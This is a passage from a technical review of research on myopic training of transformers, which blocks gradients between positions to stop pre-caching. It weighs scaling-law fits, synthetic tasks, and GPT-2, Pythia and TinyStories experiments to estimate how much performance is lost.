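| Lower exponents | 0.12 nats, 1.6× | 0.086 nats, 2.1× | 0.031 nats, 3.6× |
| Higher floor | 0.12 nats, 1.6× | 0.12 nats, 3.1× | 0.12 nats, over 6 million× |

In the row for lower exponents, the gap in nats falls by three quarters while the cost in compute more than doubles, so someone who looked only at the loss would think the problem was going away. With a constant factor, the gap has to shrink in proportion to the reducible loss, so a constant factor can't by itself explain a gap that grows in nats, as in the Conjecture runs and in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Lower exponents can make the gap grow for a while if the two methods start out nearly equal. But as long as the floors are the same, both losses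 approach the same value, so the gap eventually has to close.

A higher floor means that a gap would remain even with unlimited parameters and text. This is plausible for restricted attention when the restriction keeps useful information permanently out of reach. It is less obvious for myopic training, because a myopic model with unlimited capacity could presumably do the missing preparation at the position that needs it. That would suggest lower exponents rather than a higher floor. But this argument concerns infinitely large models, and at the sizes anyone can train in practice, a slowly closing gap could look the same as a permanent one.

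### Why a few small runs cannot settle it

Suppose a laboratory trains both kinds of model at 31, 62, 124 and 248 million parameters. If the restriction raises the floor, the gap is 0.12 nats at every size. If it lowers the exponents as in the table, the gaps are 0.124, 0.125, 0.120 and 0.111 nats. The two series differ by at most 0.009 nats, but at 124 billion parameters one implies a multiplier of 3.6 and the other a multiplier in the millions.

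An error of 0.009 nats is easy to make. When Chen and colleagues trained one of their modified transformers with settings tuned for the ordinary one, the loss rose by 0.0078 nats at one small size. When they used those settings at every size, the modified model's better scaling exponent disappeared.

Even with more runs, the fit is ambiguous. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published collections of training runs, including the data that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered. They fitted the formula above in the standard way, then searched for other constants that fitted the same runs at least as well. They extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest training compute in each collection, which at 20 tokens per parameter means a model about 17 times bigger. Depending on the collection, the compute needed for a given loss was 14 to 146 times higher under the most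 pessimistic fit than under the most optimistic one. These ranges may be too narrow, since the search could have missed more extreme fits.

Some of that spread comes from poor fitting. Mlodozeniec and Frei also developed a method that provably comes within a chosen distance of the best fit, and used it to find that the standard procedure's error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. Better fitting does not remove the ambiguity, though. On artificial data, two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible error still differed by a factor of 75 in compute.

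This seems to conflict with the results of Gadre and colleagues, but I think both findings are right, because predicting a loss is easier than predicting the compute needed to reach it. Gadre and colleagues fitted a scaling law to just five small runs, and it predicted well the losses of two models, with 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, that took up to 300 times as much compute. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, an error of 0.01 nats corresponds to about 4% of the compute at 124 million parameters and 45% at 70 billion. A forecast can therefore be very good in nats and still be of little use for working out a compute multiplier. The extra compute a restriction requires is even harder to estimate, because it depends on the difference between two forecasts, each with its own errors.

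### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods need tuning at every size. Researchers usually have good settings for ordinary training, and if they reuse them for a constrained model, the measured gap includes the effect of bad settings as well as that of the restriction. A new method can likewise look better than it is when the old one is poorly tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compares 11 optimizers, the procedures that turn gradients into parameter changes. Many of the speedups that earlier papers had claimed over AdamW, the usual choice, came from insufficient tuning and mostly vanished in a fair comparison. Although optimizers are heavily studied, it is disputed whether their gains last as models grow. In the 2025 study, the remaining speedup shrank with size, to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters, the largest size tested. Chen and colleagues cite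 two studies in which a newer optimizer, Muon, kept a 40% advantage in compute at all the sizes tested, provided that its settings were scaled correctly.

The two methods should also get the same resources, and parameter count is a poor measure of those. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, including ALBERT, which reuses the same parameters in every layer. Its large ALBERT had 34 million parameters but used almost as much computation per pass as an ordinary transformer with 738 million. Equal resources are easy to arrange for myopic training, because models of equal size can train on the same tokens. Restricted attention saves computation, so a comparison at equal tokens and one at equal compute can give different answers. The best ratio of text to parameters may also differ between methods. Chen and colleagues found that 5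 tokens per parameter was best for their ordinary transformer and 7 to 8 for the versions that grew during training (they counted parameters differently, so this doesn't contradict the figure of 20). To measure how much extra compute a method needs, one should therefore give both methods the same compute budget and use the best ratio for each.

Several runs of each kind are necessary because training starts from random parameters and uses the text in random order, so identical recipes end at slightly different losses. This variation may not matter much for a gap of 0.12 nats, but we need to know how much the gap varies between repetitions to tell whether it has changed from 0.120 to 0.111.

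The model sizes should span orders of magnitude, because small models can be misleading about which method is better and by how much. Tay and colleagues trained most of their architectures at five sizes, from under 20 million parameters to over 2 billion. The Evolved Transformer, a variant designed by an automated search, beat the ordinary transformer by 0.02 nats at the smallest size. At the largest it was 0.06 nats worse, although it used slightly more computation. Lightweight convolutions, which replace attention with a fixed pattern of reading nearby tokens, were 0.03 nats behind at the smallest size, 17 million parameters, and 0.26 behind at the largest. However, Tay and colleagues used the same training procedure for all ten architectures, so some of this could be a failure to tune the unusual ones.

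The fitted exponent also depends on which runs are included and how they are trained and fitted. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *Gemstones* (2025), trained 22 models with between 50 million and 2 billion parameters and saved over 4,000 intermediate versions. They then estimated the exponent for how the best model size grows with compute in many different ways. Using one common method, they found an exponent of 0.46 from all the saved versions and 0.80 from only those that had seen more than 120 billion tokens. For a thousandfold increase in compute, an exponent of 0.46 implies a model 24 times bigger, while 0.80 implies one 250 times bigger. Lowering the learning rate to zero before each measurement gave 0.60, and halving it throughout gave 0.51. A different fitting method was less sensitive to these choices but put the exponent at about 0.70. A claim that some restriction changes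 an exponent should therefore hold under several reasonable ways of fitting the same runs.

Forcing both methods to have the same floor is another such choice. Chen and colleagues estimated the floor from their ordinary transformers and used it for all the other designs. This is reasonable for them because their designs shouldn't change what an ideal predictor could achieve. In a study of restrictions, a shared floor would make a higher floor show up as a lower exponent, and the forecast for large models would be much too optimistic.

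The best protection against all these problems is to leave the largest runs out of the fit and check whether the fit predicts them. Gadre and colleagues did this, as did Chen and colleagues, who trained a 7.4-billion-parameter version of their growing model using eight times as much compute as the largest run in their fit. Its loss was 0.03 nats lower than predicted, which is a good result, though the error is not negligible next to a gap of 0.12 nats. They did not train an ordinary transformer at that budget, so their estimate of a 1.8-fold advantage for the growing model there still relies on extrapolating the ordinary model's loss. Testing a forecast about the cost of myopic training requires training both a myopic and an ordinary model at the larger size, because the forecast is about the gap between them.

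## Synthetic tasks where preparation is required

Pre-caching is hard to tell from breadcrumbs in ordinary text, so researchers have built artificial data in which they know which computation is useless at the current token but necessary at a later one. This lets them test whether ordinary training produces pre-caching when the task rewards it, and whether myopic training prevents it.

### A sum of sines

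Wu and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 64 positions. At each position *n*, the model receives a random number *x*ₙ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a switch *z*ₙ, which is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. It has to output

*y*ₙ = *z*ₙ · [sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁) + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10*x*ₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − *z*ₙ) · *x*ₙ.

When the switch is off, the model has to copy the current number, and when it is on, the model has to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. The sine of the current number is never part of the current answer, but the answer at any of the next ten positions may depend on it.

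The models had two layers, which is enough for a simple pre-caching algorithm. In the first layer, every position computes the sine of its own number. In the second, attention adds up the ten earlier sines, which is easy because attention takes weighted sums. A brute-force algorithm instead does no useful work in the first layer. In the second, the position that needs the answer reads ten raw numbers and computes all the sines at once.

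Wu and colleagues expected brute force to do much worse because one layer then has to approximate a function of ten inputs, and they cite error bounds that worsen exponentially with the number of inputs. Their expectation is probably too pessimistic, since this function is a sum of ten separate sines and should need only about ten times as many units as one sine. But the layer also has to receive the ten numbers separately. Each layer has two attention heads, which read from earlier positions in parallel, and each head returns a single weighted sum that mixes the numbers. To keep them separate, the earlier positions would have to store them in different parts of their hidden states, which would also be preparation.

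The results below are Huber losses, which measure numerical error and penalise large errors less than squared error does. Wu and colleagues divided them by *p* to adjust for how often the sum is needed. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

| Training | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.3 | *p* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

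Compared with always answering zero, ordinary training reduces the error by more than 99% at *p* = 0.3, while myopic training reduces it by 18%. At *p* = 1, the myopic model does no better than always answering zero. A possible reason is that no position then needs its own number, so myopic training does not reward keeping that number readable. At lower values of *p*, each position sometimes has to copy its number, and later positions can use the copy as a breadcrumb.

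The result for *p* = 0.01 is perhaps the most surprising, because the ordinary model learns to compute each sine even though there is a 90% chance that none of the next ten positions will use it. Preparation takes almost nothing away from this model's current prediction, since copying a number takes little of the first layer's capacity. In the terms used earlier, the task has a large malus and hardly any bonus, so it can't show what happens when preparation competes with the current prediction.

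More training would probably not have helped the myopic model. One of the paper's authors, quoted in *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’*, says that the ordinary model's loss was flat at zero for most of the run, while the myopic model's loss stayed at its initial value throughout. The author can't rule out a sudden late drop, however.

Wu and colleagues also examined how the ordinary model solves the task, using linear probes, which are regressions that estimate a quantity from a hidden state. For numbers drawn this way, *x* and sin(10*x*) have a correlation below 10⁻²⁰, so a linear probe can't get one from the other. Before the first layer, the hidden state at position *n* correlates only with *x*ₙ. After the first layer, it also correlates with sin(10*x*ₙ), but with none of the earlier sines. After the second layer, it correlates with the ten earlier sines too,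 and all ten lie along the same direction, as expected if the model had stored their sum. This matches the pre-caching algorithm step by step. In the myopic model, the correlations look more like a crude version of brute force.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the task has an "inherently high" myopia gap. "Inherently" seems too strong, because the gap also depends on the architecture, and they tested only one model size. A myopic model with more heads and wider layers might manage the brute-force algorithm much better.

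### Multiplication and padding

Multiplication is closer to what people ask of language models than a task designed to reward preparation. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 10 million products of numbers with up to eight digits. Each digit was a separate token, the lowest digit came first, and every number was padded with zeros to a fixed length. With factors padded to four digits, 62 × 47 = 2914 becomes 2 6 0 0 * 7 4 0 0 = 4 1 9 2 0 0 0 0. While the model reads the factors, partial products don't help it predict the next digit, which is random. They become useful only after the equals sign.

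An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. When either factor had at most three digits, both models were correct at least 99% of the time. Differences appeared with longer numbers:

| Digits in the first and second factor | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 and 8 | 99% | 26% |
| 6 and 5 | 59% | 27% |
| 7 and 4 | 96% | 60% |
| 8 and 4 | 51% | 41% |

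These gaps are hard to compare with a gap in nats. The product of a four-digit and an eight-digit number has up to 12 digits, so if errors were independent, a model that gets 89% of the digits right would get only about a quarter of the answers right. The gap also depends on the order of the factors, even though the product doesn't. It is 73 percentage points when the four-digit number comes first but only 10 when the eight-digit number does, mainly because the ordinary model does much worse in that order. Neither model seems to have learned a general method of multiplication.

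The myopic model still multiplies quite well, and breadcrumbs may explain part of this. To produce a digit of the answer, a model has to add several products and take the last digit of the sum. The rest of the sum is the carry. When the model writes the lowest digit first, the next position needs that carry, so computing one digit also helps with the next without deliberate preparation.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the models use padding zeros as extra room for computation. The idea comes from *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024), which showed that transformers can use meaningless filler tokens, such as a row of dots, to solve two hard algorithmic tasks that they can't solve by answering immediately. The paper also found that models learn to use such tokens only with difficulty. The multiplication experiment used factors of at most five digits, padded with zeros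 to either five or ten digits. Padding both factors to ten digits gives the model ten more positions before it has to answer.

With the longer padding, the ordinary model did better, getting 99% of the products of two five-digit numbers right, but the myopic model's accuracy fell from 39% to 5% on five-digit numbers and from 98% to 43% on four-digit numbers.

The ordinary model improves because it works on the product while it reads the zeros. Myopic training doesn't encourage this, because the next token at most of these positions is another zero, which partial products don't help to predict. This explains why the myopic model doesn't benefit from the padding, but not why the padding harms it. Wu and colleagues suggest that the harm occurs because longer inputs make it harder for attention to find the relevant digits. The full sequence grows from 22 tokens to 42, since the answer is padded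 too.

They did not test this second explanation separately. The ordinary model has to find the digits in the same longer input, so either its extra computation more than makes up for the difficulty or it has learned to make the digits easier to find, perhaps by marking each digit's hidden state so that later positions can detect it. Such a mark doesn't help the current prediction, so myopic training would not encourage it, and the trouble with attention would then be another result of blocking preparation. Training a myopic model that can't attend to the padding zeros would help settle this. If its accuracy returned to the level reached with five-digit padding, that would show the zeros had been interfering with attention.

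Wu and colleagues mention a possible safety benefit. If myopic models can't compute anything useful at filler tokens, it may be easier to understand what they are doing at each position. The experiment supports this for padding zeros in multiplication, but the same restriction also lowered accuracy.

### When shared parameters can replace preparation

All the myopic models so far shared their parameters across positions. Rofin and colleagues designed two tasks to separate the effect of this sharing from the effect of pre-caching. Each sequence starts with ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, followed by ten tokens that depend on them. Suppose the first ten are A B C A B C C A C C. In the Majority task, the rest of the sequence repeats the most frequent token, which here is C. In Conditioned Majority, it repeats the token that most often comes directly after A, which here is B. If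 tokens tie, the rest of the sequence is a random mix of them.

A single attention layer can solve Majority by reading all ten tokens with equal weight. Conditioned Majority needs two layers, much like the induction head described earlier. The first layer must record at each position whether the preceding token was A, and the second must use this record to count the tokens that follow an A. Since the first ten tokens are random, the record doesn't help predict any of them.

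Rofin and colleagues used myopic training to remove pre-caching. To remove sharing, they used one set of parameters for the first ten positions and another for the rest, but later positions could still attend to earlier ones. When they removed both, nothing in the second half of a sequence could influence how the model processed the first half. They trained two-layer models with ten random seeds for each combination and measured accuracy on the eleventh token, the first that depends on the rule.

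| Training | Parameters | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | shared | 100% | 99% |
| Ordinary | separate | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | shared | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic | separate | 96% | 76% |

Myopic training hardly affects Majority, because the position that gives the answer can count the raw tokens itself. On Conditioned Majority, myopic training partly fails whether or not the positions share parameters, because the record of a preceding A is not directly useful at any position. The myopic models still do better than blind guessing, which would be right about half the time because any of the tied tokens counts as correct, so they must have found some weaker substitute for the two-layer method.

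In probes of the hidden states over the first ten tokens, the features the tasks require were weakest in models with neither pre-caching nor sharing, and restoring one of the two made them stronger. On Conditioned Majority, models with ordinary training represented the preceding token more clearly when their parameters were separate than when they were shared. Rofin and colleagues suggest that the model with shared parameters had learned a less robust shortcut. Sharing can therefore also lead a model away from the intended solution, even when pre-caching is available.

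### Board squares that don't affect the next move

Othello is a more complicated test because a feature that is useless for one move can be essential a few moves later. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it traps. Rofin and colleagues trained a six-layer transformer on random legal games. Each token gives only the square where a player put a disc, so the model has to work out who owns each square from the list of moves.

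They called a square useful if changing the owner of its disc would change the set of legal next moves, and useless otherwise. Linear probes recovered both kinds of square from the hidden states, but recovered the useful ones better at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. This may explain why earlier researchers found the model's representation of the board fragile, especially for positions that allow the same moves.

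To find out where the representation came from, Rofin and colleagues repeated the training run with the same random seed and order of games. At each step, they measured how far the direct, pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient moved the representation towards its final form. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for the totals over the run. A positive number means that the corresponding part of the gradient helped build the representation.

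| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For useless squares, the direct part makes no clear difference, as expected, while the pre-cached and shared parts both help. Even though the shared part seems to contribute more, the myopic version of the model, which lacks pre-caching, represented the board much worse and predicted moves less accurately. These results are compatible because the shared part includes preparation at other positions, which myopic training also removes.

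The Othello evidence is weaker than the evidence from the toy tasks. Rofin and colleagues trained with only one seed, so the intervals can't reflect differences between training runs. They measured the influence on 16 central squares at every fourth move, and describe the results for individual squares as quite noisy. The myopic model's training was also unstable, so it's hard to tell how much of its poor performance comes from missing preparation and how much from the instability.

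### What a larger model might change

The models had roughly 400,000 parameters for the sine and majority tasks, about 5 million for Othello, and 124 million for multiplication. These results can't show a trend with size, because the tasks differ and nobody trained models of two sizes on the same task. The experiments show that transformers can learn to pre-cache and that blocking gradients can prevent it, but they provide no direct evidence about whether the resulting loss in performance grows with model size.

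The multiplication results suggest how such evidence could mislead. Both models succeed when one factor is short and almost always fail when both factors have eight digits, so their accuracy differs only in between. If a larger myopic model could multiply four digits by eight, the gap on that problem would close. But a larger ordinary model might by then multiply much longer numbers, and the gap would reappear there. An experimenter who kept the task fixed would conclude that myopia hurts less as models grow, while one who gave larger models harder problems could conclude the opposite.

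The text a language model is trained on determines the mix of problems it faces. Some may resemble Conditioned Majority, where the model needs a record that has no immediate use anywhere, and others may resemble Majority, where the model can do all the work at the position where the answer is needed. The artificial tasks can't show how common each kind is in text, or how many of the harder problems a model begins to solve as it grows, so measuring how much myopic training hurts a language model requires myopic training on real text.

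## Language models trained with cross-token gradients blocked

Wu and colleagues trained language models on real text with and without gradients between positions. Their first experiment trained models of one size from random parameters, and it gives a fairly clear measure of how much myopic training worsens a small model's performance. Their second experiment started from ordinarily trained models of eight sizes. The loss in performance grew with model size, but the experiment's design could have exaggerated or understated that growth.

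### A GPT-2 model trained from scratch

In their first experiment, Wu and colleagues trained four versions of the 12-layer, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture. Each version made one pass through 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset. The versions differ in what a position gets from the positions before it.

| Model | What a position gets from earlier positions | Loss (nats) |
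|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | hidden states trained to be useful later | 3.28 |
| Myopic | hidden states trained only for their own predictions | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | hidden states of the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Transformer bigram | nothing | 5.33 |

The first two differ by 0.12 nats, which is the estimated myopia gap. The myopic model therefore typically gives the correct token a probability about 11% lower than the ordinary model does.

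The transformer bigram has the same architecture, but the keys and values of all earlier positions are zero, so it predicts from the current token alone. The ordinary model's loss is 2.05 nats lower than the bigram's, and the myopic model's is 1.93 nats lower. The myopic model thus gets 94% of the benefit of earlier tokens without being trained to prepare for later ones, which Wu and colleagues take as evidence that breadcrumbs account for most of this benefit.

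But this baseline is very weak. Even if each hidden state contained only the identity of its own token, it would help later positions a great deal by giving them access to the preceding words. Much of the 1.93 nats may therefore come from the words themselves rather than from anything the model computed about them. To separate the two, one could train a model whose positions have access to the earlier tokens but not to anything the layers computed from them. A loss of 3.5 would mean that the computed breadcrumbs reduce the loss by 0.1 nats, about as much as pre-caching does, while a loss of 4.4 would mean that they reduce it by a full nat.

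The locally myopic model's loss is only 0.02 nats lower than the ordinary model's, and this difference is the estimate of the local myopia bonus. The true bonus could be higher, since it is defined by the best possible present computation and a training run only finds a good one. It could also be lower, since some of the improvement may come from easier training. The locally myopic model had well-trained past states to read from its first step, whereas the ordinary model had to learn while its own past states were still poor. Rounding alone leaves a range of 0.01 to 0.03, and Wu and colleagues do not report the spread between repeated runs.

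Both models were trained on only 2.4 tokens per parameter, which is few by the standards of efficient training. It isn't obvious which would gain more from further training. Mechanisms that depend on preparation may take a long time to form, in which case the gap would widen, but a myopic model may also need a long time to find substitutes for them. *Distillation of ‘Do language models plan for future tokens’* quotes one of the authors as saying that the team used a single pass over a large dataset to keep overfitting and other small-dataset effects out of the comparison.

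### Whether 0.12 nats is a small effect

Wu and colleagues conclude that models of this size do not prepare for the future "to a significant extent". Some readers drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same table. They consider the 0.12-nat gap far from trivial and more relevant than the local bonus.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The bonus of 0.02 shows that the ordinary model gives up very little current accuracy to prepare, so Wu and colleagues seem to be right on that point. But preparation can be valuable even when it barely reduces current accuracy, as in the sine task, where the ordinary model had plenty of room to compute the sines. The gap measures how much a developer would lose by forbidding preparation. The 2.05 nats separating an ordinary model from one with no access to the past are a poor standard for judging that loss, because nobody would consider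 deploying the latter. A better standard is the extra compute needed to recover 0.12 nats, which is roughly 60% for a model this small, according to the scaling formulas.

An average over all tokens also doesn't show which tokens the myopic model predicts worse. If myopic training made no difference to 95% of tokens, a gap of 0.12 would mean a gap of 2.4 nats on each of the others, where the myopic model would give the right token about an eleventh of the probability that the ordinary model gives it. The multiplication results show that damage can be concentrated like this, since the myopic model there was as good as the ordinary one on short numbers and much worse on some longer ones. Wu and colleagues did not break the loss down by type of token.

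### Where in the text the gap appears

The researchers broke the loss down by position using PG-19, a collection of books, because longer texts let them slide a window along and average many predictions for each position. On a sample of 100,000 tokens, the overall losses were 4.67 nats for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one. Both losses are much higher than on MS MARCO, as expected for an unfamiliar kind of text, but the gap of 0.10 is similar.

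The myopic model predicts better at the start of the context window but quickly falls behind as the preceding text gets longer. At the first position, neither model has earlier text to read, so preparing for later positions can only hurt the ordinary model's prediction. Its deficit there is a direct sign that it gives up some accuracy at the current position to prepare for later ones. Further along, the ordinary model can draw on more and more earlier preparation that the myopic model lacks. Wu and colleagues suggest that this disadvantage may compound.

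The pattern suggests that 64 tokens may be too few to show the full gap. How much longer sequences would add depends on whether the gap levels off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it averages 0.05 nats over the first 20 positions and 0.15 over the other 44, or 0.12 overall. If it stays at 0.15 from then on, the average over 2,048 tokens rises only to 0.15. If it instead grows by 0.02 with every doubling of the length, the average reaches 0.22. Developers train models on sequences of thousands of tokens or more, so the measured gap probably understates what they would lose by blocking cross-token gradients, though nobody has measured by how much.

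In Pythia-410M, the myopic part of the gradient was consistently larger than the part from later losses. Wu and colleagues conclude that the immediate prediction dominates training, and the measurements might seem to suggest that preparation matters little.

The relative size of the myopic and cross-token parts of the gradient may describe what moves the parameters, but it is little evidence of how much the model ends up preparing for later tokens. At a minimum of the ordinary loss the total gradient is zero, so the two parts must be equal in size and opposite in direction, whether the model prepares a great deal or hardly at all. If the myopic part was still larger late in training, either the model had not reached a minimum or the sampled text added more noise to that part. The measurement also covers only one model size, so it can't show a trend as models grow.

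### Eight Pythia models

To test the effect of size, Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each once with ordinary gradients and once with myopic ones. Every run used the same 10 million sequences of 64 tokens from the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. From the 70-million-parameter model upward, the gap in loss between the two versions increased with size. *Distillation* reports a similar pattern on various benchmarks. Wu and colleagues give both sets of results as graphs, without a table of the losses. They conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion parameters, and suggest that the larger models are "planning for the future" in a way that small ones cannot.

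In June 2024 the paper did not yet include these results, and *Distillation* described them from a draft. They changed the paper's message, because the GPT-2 experiment alone suggested that developers could adopt myopic training with little loss in performance.

The GPT-2 models started from random parameters, but Wu and colleagues started every Pythia run from the finished checkpoint of that size, because the dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch. Both versions therefore begin as the same ordinary model, with a gap of exactly zero, and the final gap measures how far they had moved apart when the data ran out.

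In the earlier example with features A and B, the model had room for only one feature, B saved 0.5 nats later but nothing now, and the myopia gap was 0.1 nats. Fine-tuning starts with B in place. If myopic updates overwrite B before the model has learned A, the gap rises to 0.5 and falls to 0.1 only once A is fully learned. An experimenter who stops early could measure almost any value from 0 to 0.5.

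The starting point can bias the gap either way. Preparation left over from the original training would make myopic models look better than they should, while half-finished reorganisation would make them look worse. To interpret the trend with size, we would need to know how these effects change between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters, and the training settings varied considerably over that range. In the table below, the learning rates and batch sizes (in sequences) come from Wu and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from them.

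| Model | Learning rate | Batch size | Updates | Tokens per parameter | Learning rate × updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 0.0004 | 512 | 19,500 | 46 | 7.8 |
| 31M | 0.0004 | 512 | 19,500 | 21 | 7.8 |
| 70M | 0.00012 | 512 | 19,500 | 9.1 | 2.3 |
| 160M | 0.00012 | 512 | 19,500 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 410M | 0.00012 | 256 | 39,100 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 1B | 0.00012 | 128 | 78,100 | 0.64 | 9.4 |
| 1.4B | 0.00012 | 128 | 78,100 | 0.46 | 9.4 |
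| 2.8B | 0.00008 | 64 | 156,300 | 0.23 | 12.5 |

All models were trained on 640 million tokens. The smallest got 46 tokens per parameter, enough to retrain it more or less completely, while the largest got less than a quarter of a token per parameter. If the larger models had too little text to replace the preparation they lost, their measured gap is too large, and the results exaggerate how much the gap grows with model size.

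The last column is a crude measure of how far training could move the parameters from the checkpoint, since with common optimizers the learning rate roughly limits how far each update moves each parameter. It increases more than fivefold from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the same range in which the gap grew. The ordinary version starts close to a minimum of its own loss, so training doesn't push it in any particular direction, but the myopic version keeps moving away from the preparation it inherited. More movement could therefore widen the gap even if the underlying effect of myopia were the same at every size.

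This is only a possibility. Small batches make the updates noisier, and noisy updates partly cancel out, so the real distances grow less than the column suggests. More updates also give a model more chances to find myopic substitutes. Still, the two smallest models, which lie outside the reported trend, are also the two trained with a learning rate more than three times higher. A graph of the gap during each run would help, because the final values are probably too low if the gap was still widening at the end, and probably too high if it had peaked and was closing again.

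Wu and colleagues used the same settings for ordinary and myopic training at each model size. That is fair in one sense, but the settings were close to those others had used to train ordinary models, and nobody tuned them for myopic ones. If the best settings for myopic models are different, and differ more as the models get larger, this also exaggerates how much the gap between the two kinds of model grows with size.

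The short sequences probably have the opposite effect. Larger models tend to make better use of distant text, and some of what they compute in advance may become useful only hundreds of tokens later. A 64-token sequence ends before that computation could help, so losing it doesn't widen the gap. In a test on long documents, the gap might grow more steeply with model size.

More of the biases seem to exaggerate the growth than to understate it, but their sizes are unknown. The informal Conjecture runs, in which the team tuned the settings separately for each architecture, also found growth. The two experiments don't share all the same weaknesses, so it is more likely than not that the gap in nats grows over this range. The rate of growth is less certain, and neither experiment supports extrapolating to models a thousand times larger.

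### A much larger gap in much smaller models

Rofin and colleagues trained myopic and ordinary models on TinyStories, a dataset of short children's stories written by GPT-4. The models had four layers, hidden states of 128 numbers, and about 800,000 parameters, not counting the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. They trained the models for 1,000 steps on sequences of 64 tokens and repeated this with ten random seeds. The myopic models reached a higher loss, 3.29 ± 0.02 nats, compared with 2.53 ± 0.10 for the ordinary ones.

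This gap of 0.76 nats is more than six times the one in GPT-2. The myopic models typically gave the correct token less than half the probability that the ordinary ones did. With ten seeds and so little overlap, chance can't explain the difference. According to Rofin and colleagues, the gap was present from very early in training.

Between these two results, myopia hurt performance less at the larger model size, contrary to the Pythia trend. But the experiments also differ in nearly everything else, so size may not explain the difference.

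The most obvious possible explanation is where the gradients are blocked. Rofin and colleagues block them after the keys and values are computed, and Wu and colleagues block them before. Suppose finding the subject of a sentence would help the model predict the verb. If the block comes before the keys, the loss on the verb can train the key weights to make nouns easy to find. If it comes after, only the query weights can adapt, and the key weights get no training signal from how other positions use the keys. A model trained this way may be bad at using earlier tokens in general.

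Rofin and colleagues' findings on grammar fit this explanation. They tested whether linear probes could recover the ten most common parts of speech and the ten most common grammatical relations from the hidden states. The probes did about equally well on myopic and ordinary models, so simple syntax survives myopic training. In the ordinary models, the direct part of the gradient had also contributed more to these features than the pre-cached part. This makes sense, because knowing that the current word is an adjective helps a lot with predicting the next one. Since the myopic models' hidden states still contain the grammar but their predictions are much worse, part of the trouble may be that later positions can't read what those states contain.

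Each training sequence was an excerpt from a longer story, and the one exception among the features they studied was how far into the story the excerpt came. The models represented this feature to some extent. In the two middle layers, the pre-cached part of the gradient began to contribute more to it than the direct part did partway through training. Position in a story is more abstract than whether a word is a noun, so the myopic models may have lost other information of that kind. Rofin and colleagues conclude that coherent text needs pre-caching, but they base this on the higher loss and did not assess the coherence of the stories that the models wrote.

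The length of training may matter too. The ordinary models varied more between seeds than the myopic ones, which could mean that some had acquired a useful mechanism by step 1,000 and others were only starting to. The GPT-2 models trained for about nine times as many steps. The data may also matter, because children's stories repeat a few names often, and mechanisms that continue repetitions, such as induction heads, are a standard case where preparation helps. Size could still be part of the explanation, since a model with four narrow layers has little capacity to do at the current position the work that earlier positions left undone.

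Applying both cuts to the same TinyStories models would settle much of this with little compute. If the gap fell from 0.76 to something near 0.1 with the cut that Wu and colleagues used, the 0.76 would mostly reflect a failure to read. If the gap hardly changed, then very small models do depend heavily on preparation, and the gap might first shrink and then widen as models grow. For now, the choice of data, cut and training length seems to affect the gap at least as much as model size does, so results from different laboratories can't be plotted on one curve.

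No one seems to have published a repetition of the Pythia comparison since 2024, or a myopic run with more than 2.8 billion parameters. A cleaner version would not need more compute. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the eight sizes took about 2.3 × 10^19 operations for each kind of training. The same amount would train the five smallest models, up to 410 million parameters, from random parameters on 20 tokens per parameter. This would cover a smaller range of sizes, but there would be no earlier training to undo, and the amount of text would grow in proportion to the model.

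### Gradients cut at other boundaries

Some architectures block gradients between tokens only at certain boundaries, for practical reasons. Transformer-XL (2019) processes a long text in segments. Each segment can read the stored hidden states of the previous one, but no gradient flows back through them, because backpropagating through the whole text would take too much memory. Memorizing Transformers (2022) store keys and values from much further back and also send no gradient into the store. Wu and colleagues and Rofin and colleagues happen to block gradients at the same two places, the hidden states and the keys and values.

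If we divide the ten-token Eiffel Tower example into two segments of five, 25 of the 45 cross-position terms disappear. With a thousand tokens in segments of a hundred, about 90% disappear. The effect should still be much milder than that of myopic training. The remaining terms link nearby positions, and those are probably the positions that most preparation helps. All positions also share their parameters, so anything a model learns to prepare for use within a segment will also be in the hidden states that the next segment reads. The only preparation that training fails to reward is the kind whose benefits nearly always come after the boundary. The key and value weights also keep learning from attention within the segment, so they are still trained to read other positions even under the second kind of cut.

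Results from these architectures don't show how much blocking gradients hurts performance, because the usual comparison is with a model that can't read the earlier text at all. Reading stored states without gradients improves on that baseline. The relevant comparison would be with a model that reads the same states and sends gradients through them, at several model sizes and segment lengths. Segments of one token would be myopic training and a single segment covering the whole text would be ordinary training, so testing lengths in between would show the distance beyond which preparing for later tokens helps little.

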